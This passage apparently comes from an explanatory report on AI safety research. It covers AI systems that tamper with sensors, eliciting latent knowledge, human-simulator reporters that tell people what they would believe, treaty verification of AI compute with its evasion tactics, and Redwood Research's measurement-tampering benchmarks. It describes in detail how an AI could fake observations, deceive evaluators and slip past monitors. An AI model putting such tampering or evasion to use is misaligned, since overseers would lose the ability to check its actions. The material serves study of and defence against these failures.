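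A hidden sensor also becomes less informative if a developer keeps adjusting the system until it passes. Suppose that out of 100 candidate systems, 20 protect the diamond, 70 fool only the main camera, and 10 fool the hidden sensor too. Thirty systems pass the hidden sensor's check, and two thirds of those protect the diamond. Now suppose the developer retrains the 70 that failed until they pass, and half learn to protect the diamond while half learn to fool the hidden sensor. All 100 systems now pass, but only 55 protect the diamond.

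A developer could try to avoid tampering by using imaginary sensors. The developer would install real sensors in random places, train the predictor to give a sensor's reading from a written description, and then ask for the readings of many sensors that do not exist. But every description in the training data would refer to a real sensor, and a good predictor might be able to detect that a newly described one was missing. Its training would not have taught it what to do in this case. It might infer that the records were unusual and predict an unusual entry, rather than what the sensor would have shown.

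Even a sensible answer about what an imaginary sensor would have shown might not help. If the system looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have tampered with that one too, so the correct prediction would be a false reading.

The owner could also investigate afterwards, for example by asking a second AI system to help build an X-ray machine that would show whether the vault was empty. This would fail if the first system had tampered with the experiment's equipment too. The second system might also fake evidence of tampering in a vault that nobody had touched. The owner could try to tell real evidence from fake by how many steps it took to produce, since exposing an existing trick should take fewer steps than faking one.

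The Alignment Research Center shows how this could go wrong with a system that spends $10N + 100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. If faking the evidence takes 200 steps, exposing 200 steps of tampering is much quicker, because it takes only ten. But exposing 3,100 steps of tampering would take 300 steps, so faking the evidence would be quicker and the vault would look untouched.

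The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible, and accepts that the proposals may work in practice. Christiano and colleagues also think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, sensors may stop working as a safeguard once a system can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will be. Second, it would be dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They would rather ask the predictor directly what the cameras miss.

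For current systems, the case for ordinary sensors is stronger than these counterexamples suggest, because most of them require a system that can anticipate nearly everything its owner might do. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins by rereading ordinary records.

### Measuring what a data centre is doing

Governments could also use sensors to check how people use AI chips. If they agreed to limit the training of very capable models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. A data centre operator that wanted to cheat would know which readings looked good and could act to produce them, much like the system in the vault. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking what happens at declared data centres and making sure that there are no undeclared ones.

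At a declared site, a power meter can show that a large training run is probably taking place. In each training step, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use about 30% less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle even as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

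On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods when the site was mainly answering users' requests. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm.

They then tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. A day of readings still exposed 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site. If one site in 1,000 were cheating in this way, a little under half of the alarms would be real. In an experiment with a small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

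Real data centres may be harder to monitor than simulated ones. The meter detects a regular cycle, but other work can have a similar one. An operator could also hide the cycle with a battery that charges and discharges in time with it. Inspectors could then place a meter between the battery and the chips.

It is much harder to tell from a power meter how much computing took place. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the format of the numbers and their values. An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work, without raising the total on the meter. The same three researchers examined this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, where Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive a limit on the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity:

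$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{c} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right].$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the most and least energy that one declared operation could need, and $c$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could need. The term $b$ allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the hidden work could run. The left-hand expression is the amount of hidden work that the spare energy could power, and the right-hand one is the amount that would fit into the spare time.

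For Nvidia's A100 chip, the three energy figures were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, $b$ was about 0.26 and $\gamma$ was 2. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of capacity and both expressions equal about 1.16. The meter could therefore miss more hidden work than the machine could do if it spent all its time on declared work. This limit assumes that everything favours the cheater at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. They could lower the limit to 0.059 only by adding several conditions, including knowing the chips' clock speed, which no outside inspector can currently verify.

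Inspectors can learn more by measuring each chip separately. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. They could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, and tested their detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixed brief updates to a small part of the model with ordinary use, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. Such probes require access to the hardware, and probably inspectors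 on site.

Chips also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use, which take far fewer resources to monitor. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. Their method wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. These figures assume that the operator cannot alter the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

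Network traffic could reveal more about what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would copy the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer could compare it with the operator's account of the work. In principle, this could show whether a training run was the one the operator had declared. An operator might evade this check by disguising the traffic or using a connection that the devices did not cover. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis as unsolved research problems, so nobody yet knows how often the method would be wrong.

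*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests monitoring traffic in and out of the building, as a separate task from counting the chips. This monitoring could make it harder to move a model's weights elsewhere without permission.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Chip counts can be used to estimate how much hardware is unaccounted for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Drawing on these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think further work could trace much of the rest, but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre, but it doesn't help locate one. Finding a chip is much harder than identifying its owner,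 and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total.

New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them or their most important parts. Someone could still divert chips during transport. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a secret factory for advanced chips is not currently realistic because it would be too large and complex.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue disappears as sites get smaller. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how long each site would take to perform $10^{24}$ operations, assuming that each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations.

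| Chips (in H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual on a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 290 days |

An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the proposed limit in about a month and have a good chance of escaping notice. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records. A constant load of 10 megawatts is unusual, but millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts.

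These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its operator tried hard to hide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a large data centre could be hidden underwater. This is technically possible, but the site would be very difficult to operate because training runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance. Satellites might also spot its construction. An ordinary industrial building would be an easier hiding place, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. The paper concludes that no single detection method would rule out an underwater site, but several together would make one much harder to hide.

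### Cameras, seals and the nuclear comparison

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can use cameras and seals to check that its chips stay there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cameras would mainly be used to make sure that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras, and would also monitor the entrances. A tamper-evident seal shows whether somebody has opened a server cabinet since the last inspection. An operator might try to work in a camera's blind spot, replace its feed with old footage, copy a seal or get into the cabinet without breaking the seal.

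Nuclear inspectors already use this combination on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The system can work even if some devices can be defeated. If a camera stops working or a seal is broken, inspectors can ask why and, as Baker and colleagues note, treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The same approach could work for AI, as long as an operator's tampering left a visible trace.

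The comparison is weaker for monitoring how people use the equipment. A radiation sensor can respond to the dangerous material itself, whereas an AI chip looks the same on camera whether people are using it to train a forbidden model or to answer harmless questions. Cameras and seals can therefore confirm that 10,000 chips are still in their cabinets, but inspectors need power or network measurements to find out what the chips are doing. Even then, measurements from around a data centre would provide only some clues, according to the proposed treaty, which would combine them with cameras, inspectors and security features in the chips.

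Nuclear inspections also show the danger of inspecting only the sites a government declares. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years when they learned, after the 1991 Gulf War, that the country had also been running a secret weapons programme. Better cameras at those sites would not have revealed activity elsewhere. Similarly, if someone copied a dangerous model to computers that no inspector knew about, the sensors at the original data centre would at best record the transfer.

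Even perfect measurements at a known site would not answer the most important question about a model, which is what it will try to do. A power meter can show that somebody trained a model, and a camera can show that the chips are still there. But two models of the same size and design perform almost the same calculations, even if one is misaligned and the other isn't. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a developer had kept a training run below an agreed size without knowing whether the limit made the model safe.

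## Asking a predictive model what the sensors miss

A model that predicts what sensors will show may have to infer things that the sensors never record. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief puts a photograph of one in front of the lens. Something in its calculations almost certainly depended on the photograph. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train the model to answer questions about what it has inferred. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its output.

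If the model answered "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject the plan without understanding the trick, no matter how good the footage looked.

### What a solution must do

The starting point is a model $M$ that a developer has trained to keep some loss $\mathcal{L}$ low, such as the error in its predicted footage. A solution is a way to train a modified model, $M^+$, that also answers questions in ordinary language. It must meet three conditions:

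- $M^+$ costs about as much to train and run as $M$.
- It predicts about as well, so $\mathcal{L}(M^+) \approx \mathcal{L}(M)$.
- When somebody asks it a question, it does not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer $A'$.

The limit on cost matters because a company under competitive pressure might otherwise choose a cheaper system that could not answer questions.

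Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knows", but they list signs that together mark a clear case of a model knowing something. The question must be about something concrete, such as where the diamond is, and the model must be able to use the relevant words as people do. Some feature of the model's calculations must also track the diamond and improve its predictions. If such a model answers that the diamond is in the room after a thief has taken it, it has clearly failed. They set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

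### Two reporters that fit the same data

The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. People would train it on situations they fully understand. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough to spot. They would hope that the reporter's answers remained true for cleverer plans.

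To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In a very small network, the system's actions affect whether there is a photograph in front of the camera and whether the diamond is in the room, and those two facts determine the footage. The predictor works forwards from the actions, while people, who can't follow complicated actions, work backwards from the footage.

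Training could then produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" looks up the predictor's value for "diamond in the room" and puts it into words. A "human simulator" calculates what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
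|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hides the theft with a crooked photograph | Diamond, with the photograph's edge showing | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hides the theft with a perfect photograph | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Suppose people think there is a theft on 10% of days and that 1% of thieves could fake the footage perfectly. When they see a diamond, they will put the probability that it is there at

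$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The simulator will therefore answer "yes", even if the predictor has worked out from the actions that there will be a perfect photograph.

Both reporters match all the labels in the training data, so the data alone can't favour the translator. A labelling mistake would even favour the simulator, which would reproduce it, while the translator would be penalised for its correct answer. If the owner then used a simulator to choose plans, the search would again favour plans that fool people.

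Real models are much messier than a Bayesian network. Christiano and colleagues argue that this messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier to train, so a method should at least work in the simple case.

### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper. One person suggests a training method, and another looks for a possible world in which it would produce a reporter that lies. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

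One proposal is to have a person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. Because the operator labels the example, a reporter that copies the observer would get it wrong. But training could produce a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws, which would agree with the operator every time and still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

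AI assistants could help people learn such facts, but this might be impractical even if the assistants were perfectly honest. A model can learn to predict how proteins fold without anyone being able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does, and training a model that could also explain it might take far more computing. If learning everything the predictor has learned would take people too much computing, a reporter could answer as the best-informed human would and still miss some of those facts.

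People could instead use a computer search to find the changes to their own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage but would no longer know how to answer their original question.

### Penalties and consistency checks

If data can't separate the two reporters, a developer might be able to favour the translator by penalising complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. Suppose that human reasoning takes a million lines of code to describe. For a simple predictor, the dictionary might take 10,000 lines, so the penalty would favour the translator. But for a very large and strange predictor, the dictionary might take two million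 lines, and the penalty would favour the simulator instead.

A penalty for computing time looks more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the predictor's network has ten trillion parts, even looking up an answer could be slow, while a simulator that imitates human reasoning about the training examples might remain quick. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of examples would make the simulator's job hard enough for the penalty to work, and they left the question for further research.

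Another idea relies on the predictor calculating that the diamond has gone before it calculates what the camera will show, which it may do. A developer could penalize the reporter for every step of the predictor's calculation that it uses. A translator could then use only the early steps, while a simulator would also need the later ones that predict the footage. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, so the reporter with the smallest penalty will say the diamond is there without using the later steps.

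A translator's dictionary should also work with only one predictor, whereas a simulator could work with any predictor that produces footage, so a developer could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could escape the penalty by checking which predictor it was attached to and giving nonsense answers unless it was the original one. This check would need little extra code if the original predictor had a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

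People could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If it reports a theft when the photograph is crooked, but not in an almost identical theft where the photograph is straight, it is probably a simulator. But training reporters to pass such checks may produce one that gives false but consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues think such answers could sometimes be easier to produce than true ones, though they call their argument for this far from watertight.

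### The prize entries

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit better proposals. It received 197 and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, awarding 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal only had to handle the counterexamples already listed. The center then found new counterexamples to the main types of winning proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favour a translator | Counterexample |
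|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information about what the predictor has worked out | The reporter could encode the information in made-up answers to questions that people can't check |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | A simulator's answer changes abruptly once a trick becomes too fast for the camera | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the truth |
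| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression might remove the details needed to guess what people will believe | The shortest summary might itself be a description of what people will believe |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then see whether the other answers still make sense | A translator's answers should follow real causes and effects | A simulator could treat a tiny alteration as an instruction to imagine the change |
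| Train a series of reporters for gradually better predictors | An honest reporter might need only small updates to stay honest | The predictor might acquire a completely different way of predicting, for which a simulator was simpler |

Some of these counterexamples require less likely worlds than others. For instance, hiding a code in made-up answers becomes difficult if the answers have to be short and consistent with one another. The contest made it harder for the simulator to succeed, but it didn't show that any method would reliably produce a translator.

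### When the model's concepts do not match ours

A translator can only report facts that the predictor represents in some form. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space. The translator can then follow a clear but laborious rule, which is to search the points for the diamond and check whether its location is inside the vault.

Other mismatches could be much worse. A model might forecast long-term social trends without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose concepts are untidy and different from ours, rather than just more detailed or more general. Researchers can recognise some of the structure inside today's language models, but much of it remains obscure.

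They compare the task to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. Discovering the code might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it and could watch it run might need only a few years to find which part corresponded to everyday objects. The right match might be obvious once they saw it. However, nobody has described a general procedure for recognising it, and a search for any match that gives believable answers could find a simulator again.

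One way to limit the difficulty is to ask why things look as they do. A predictor that represents a chair as a set of constantly changing fields might have no concept of "the same chair", but it should still be able to distinguish a chair that nobody touched between 7:05 and 7:06 from one that somebody replaced with a careful copy. The chair looks the same in both cases, but in the second it looks that way because somebody made it match the original.

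If the predictor has no feature that tracks the diamond, it has no latent knowledge of the diamond to elicit, so even a perfect reporter would not help. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could not say whether mismatched concepts accounted for 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

### Forecasting what a system will do if it is released

A reporter could warn a developer about a dangerous AI system before its release. The developer would ask the predictor about a future in which the system was in use and people looked safe and happy on camera. They might look that way because they were safe, or because the system had replaced the footage, hired actors or put tiny computers in people's brains. If the system had done any of these things, a truthful reporter would not have to explain the technology, but it would have to make clear that people did not look safe for the usual reasons.

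Nobody has such a reporter yet, so Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked in *Conditioning Predictive Models* what people could safely do with a predictor alone. Among other uses, they suggest producing a warning shot. Before releasing a system, the developer would use the predictor to forecast what the world would look like afterward, and a prediction of a ruined world might persuade the developer to cancel the release. They think this might be enough to catch systems that are only slightly more capable than people.

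The developer would also need a forecast without the release, since the world might be heading for disaster anyway. This comparison is difficult because a predictor of this kind can only start from observations. The developer can ask what follows a news report that the company has cancelled the release, but the model will then infer why the company cancelled. In an everyday example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model that observes someone unexpectedly leaving the San Francisco area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

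Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new system is dangerous, and that the company would cancel the release of half of all dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. The system would then be dangerous in about 34% of the futures where the company cancels the release, but in only 2.7% of those where it goes ahead. A company that released the system regardless would face the full 5% risk, so the forecast would make releasing it look safer than it was.

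The company could ask about futures in which a coin toss settled the decision, so that the decision didn't depend on the danger. But a coin toss is an odd way to decide, and the model might infer an unusual cause for it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar use of a random number generator and note that the model might infer that a deceptive AI system had tampered with the generator.

This suspicion limits how unlikely an imagined future can safely be. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the model, that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would fake the observation in question. Let $r$ be the probability of the observation if no such system exists. Given the observation, the probability that it is a fake is

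$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)r}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1% and the observation has a 1% chance of occurring naturally, the model will assign a 9% probability to a fake. If the observation has only a 0.01% chance of occurring naturally, the probability of a fake rises to 91%, and the forecast will mostly describe what a hostile system would want people to see. A forecast that starts from every AI company in the world suddenly stopping work could have this problem.

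Training the model only on older data would lower $q$, because a hostile superintelligence was less likely to exist in the past. But the developer would have to give up recent data, and the model might still infer from its own existence that powerful AI had arrived.

### Asking about the time before any tampering

Another approach is to have the model predict only the period before the new system could reach the sensors. If the system would need at least a week to control the cameras, the predicted footage of the first six days should show what would really happen. Hubinger and colleagues think forecasts of a few days to a week might be safe enough to use, although still quite risky. A short period also leaves less time for someone else to build a dangerous system that could interfere.

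This would catch a system that starts stealing money or copying itself on the first day, but not a patient one that does its assigned work until it can take control. The developer also has to know how long the system would need, which is hard to judge when the system may be better at hacking than the developer. If another system had already compromised the cameras, there would be no safe period.

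A developer with access to the system's plan could try interrupting it halfway and looking for signs of tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a case where this would fail because the early steps of a perfect deception share no recognisable features with those of a clumsy one. The developer would see only harmless-looking actions.

### Predicting what later investigators would conclude

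Investigators with a year and better tools might find what today's observers would miss. A developer could ask the predictor what those investigators would eventually report and treat a predicted finding of sabotage as a warning now. This would work against any deception that long enough study would expose.

Asking the model to predict the investigators' report would fail if the investigators were themselves deceived. In the worst case that the Alignment Research Center describes, tampering connects both the cameras and the controls to a convincing simulation instead of the real world. Every result would then look normal, whatever experiments the investigators ran, so the model would correctly predict a reassuring report.

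The model might also predict a report that the investigators didn't write. Hubinger and colleagues point out that someone who saw an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have assumed that people had played it, but by 2022 would have assumed a computer had. Similarly, if a developer asks for an unusually thorough report from the future, the model may predict one written by an AI system, which could be misaligned. A published forecast can also change the future it describes.

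To get beyond fallible investigators, several contest entries proposed training a model on the judgements of a hurried reviewer, then a careful one, then a team with more time, each labelled with its level of scrutiny. The developer would then ask for the judgement at a level far above any in the data, where the answer should be the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model might instead learn to imitate a reviewer who is much better than those in the data but can still be fooled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, training them on graded levels of oversight in the hope of drawing out what they have learned about an ideal evaluator. The same objection applies, since nobody has an ideal evaluator's judgements to check the answers against.

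All these forecasts depend on the assumption that the model only predicts what people would observe, which may not be true of language models. In the online discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, one reader called the assumption extremely strong and did not expect it to be true. The reply was that the networks of causes and effects were a way of thinking about a predictor, not a claim about its inner workings. This answers part of the objection, but a developer would still need evidence that its own model was a predictor before relying on its forecasts.

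### Whether the standard is too strict

Many people who build AI systems find it excessive to reject a method because of one imagined failure. Some expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly. Others accept that the problem may arise with superintelligent systems but think people can first use weaker ones, whose work they can still check, to help solve it. Christiano and colleagues report both views, and have also met researchers who doubt that this kind of theory gets enough feedback from reality to make progress.

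They reply, as they do about sensors, that a method that depends on people checking the answers may fail soon after AI systems become more capable than people, possibly without a clear warning. Working on paper also lets them reject many ideas in the time it would take to test one.

The counterexamples don't include any estimate of how likely they are, so they can't show that simple training will fail. The strict standard is easier to justify for a reporter that helps select plans than for one that gives a single warning before release. Suppose a reporter misses 1% of tampering. If a developer asks it about a single system that nobody has adjusted to fool it, a 99% chance of exposing tampering would be extremely valuable. But if a computer searches through 10,000 plans that involve tampering and keeps those the reporter approves, about 100 will get through, and the search may choose one of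 them.

### Where the problem stands

In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. No general solution has appeared since. In 2026 Anthropic still gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise, because researchers have no simple benchmark for success.

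Researchers have made more progress with the practical version, in which they know what a model is hiding and try to get the model to reveal it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One, for example, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which often revealed the secret. These methods did not need access to the model's internal workings.

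Other methods use the model's internal state. *MechELK* (2026) searches a model's activations for features that seem to carry a fact, tests whether they affect its answers, and then strengthens them to elicit the fact. It found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality to reveal what the first leaves out. Both are in the same model, so the second has direct access to the model's internal state.

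These results support the central idea, since models often contain information they don't state. The results are weaker evidence that a reporter would be honest about things people can't check. Researchers can calculate a success rate only when they already know the right answer, and in those cases a translator and a simulator may behave identically. The secrets were also facts that people could easily put into words, so the experiments barely test the problem of mismatched concepts.

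*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language without people supplying correct descriptions. An autoencoder learns to turn data into another form from which it can rebuild the original, and here that form is text. The method avoids training on human judgements, which is what makes a simulator attractive. But it resembles the contest entries that rewarded answers for being useful to another AI system, and it faces the same objection in principle, because a text can help to rebuild the activations without being true.

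The Alignment Research Center hopes that its attempts to explain neural networks, which it also needs for estimating rare failures, will help with this problem. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director explains that if researchers understood why a model's answers were accurate during training, they could predict when the answers would stop being accurate. They might discover, for example, that the model told the truth only when it believed it was in training.

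The plan assumes that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to behave that way, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He or she puts the chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If those estimates are right, existing methods could probably be made to work, and developers might lose control simply by applying them badly. The director acknowledges this as one of the main arguments against projects like the center's.

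## Experiments in detecting tampered measurements

Testing a tampering detector requires knowing which measurements are false. The non-profit Redwood Research created four sets of artificial cases in which its researchers knew the truth but hid it from the detectors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes these cases and tests several ways of using a model's internal activations to distinguish real successes from faked ones.

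Each case consists of a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome, and the true outcome. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the text, then try to turn it into a detector of the true outcome.

The cases come in two groups. In the trusted cases, nobody tampers with the measurements, so they all match the truth. In the untrusted cases, all the measurements may be good even though the outcome is bad. The detector can learn from the measurements in both groups, but it never gets the true outcomes of the untrusted cases. A developer might face this situation after training an AI system first to imitate people and then for reward. While the system imitates people, its actions are easy to understand, so the developer can rule out tampering. Once it trains for reward, its actions may become too strange to understand.

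In the trusted cases, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are good" are either both true or both false. A detector that has learned to track the measurements instead of the outcome will therefore make no mistakes on these cases, much like the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment.

### A vault written in code

The first set of cases represents the diamond vault with short computer programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run code that can change the list or other parts of the program. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest object is as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list.

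In one real success, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass. In one faked success, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, then rewrites the commands for measuring shine and printing the list so that they always give the results for a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out as if the diamond were there.

The training data contains 5,000 trusted cases, half of them with the diamond still in place. Of the 20,000 untrusted cases, 8,000 are real successes and 2,000 are faked ones. All three measurements are bad in another 7,000, and they disagree in the remaining 3,000. The researchers wrote 105 templates for the actions by hand, so the tricks are ones that people thought of.

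The other three sets are less like the original story:

| Cases | What the detector must work out | Measurements | Training cases | Share that are faked successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed list | 25,000 | 8% |
| Stories | Will an AI system really make its target profit? | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | 3,825 | 13% |
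| Rewritten texts | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Whether the new version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 | 2% |
| Functions | Is a piece of code correct? | Between five and ten test results | 113,560 | 4.5% |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find. In some stories, the AI system plans to build a fake bank website instead of making money. The rewritten texts are the most contrived. If a text meets the condition, a model adds all three features to it, but other instructions can produce similar additions. The functions are closest to ordinary programming. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

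### What the score means

Roger and colleagues score a detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen faked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The score leaves out cases where a measurement indicates failure, because an AI system seeking reward has little reason to fake a failure.

A high score can still mean many false alarms. Suppose the detector's ratings of real and faked successes form two bell curves of the same width. If the developer sets the alarm to catch 95% of the fakes, the share of real successes that also set it off is

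$$\Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big),$$

where $A$ is the score and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Score | Real successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 55% |
| 0.93 | 33% |
| 0.96 | 20% |
| 0.985 | 8% |

In the vault's training data, where a fifth of apparent successes are fake, a detector scoring 0.93 would catch 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes but also wrongly flag about 2,600 real successes. If only one apparent success in 1,000 were fake, even a detector scoring 0.985 would raise about 80 false alarms for each fake it caught.

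### The detection techniques

The simplest baseline is to train a model on the trusted cases alone, which works only if what it learns also holds in the untrusted ones. Another is to train the model to predict the measurements in both groups, since it may be less confident about a good result when something odd has happened.

Most of the other techniques use a probe, a simple formula that calculates a rating from the predictor's activations.

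- **Evidence of tampering.** When a vault's shine is right but its hardness is wrong, somebody has probably tried to fool the measurements and only partly succeeded. The researchers train a probe to distinguish untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then apply it to cases where all the measurements are good, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.
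- **Dirtiness.** This probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted group, real and faked. Both kinds of untrusted success will look somewhat unusual, but the faked ones may look more so.
- **Concept erasure.** The researchers calculate the average difference $d$ between the activations for untrusted cases where all the measurements are good and those where at least one is bad. They remove this direction from each set of activations $z$, leaving $z - \langle z, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$, where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length one. A probe trained on trusted cases then has to rely on something other than whether the measurements are good, which might be the diamond.
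- **Exclusion.** The researchers retrain the whole model to predict each measurement in every case. But they train its overall verdict, "all good", only on trusted cases and on untrusted ones with at least one bad measurement. The model therefore never learns to give a faked success a good verdict.

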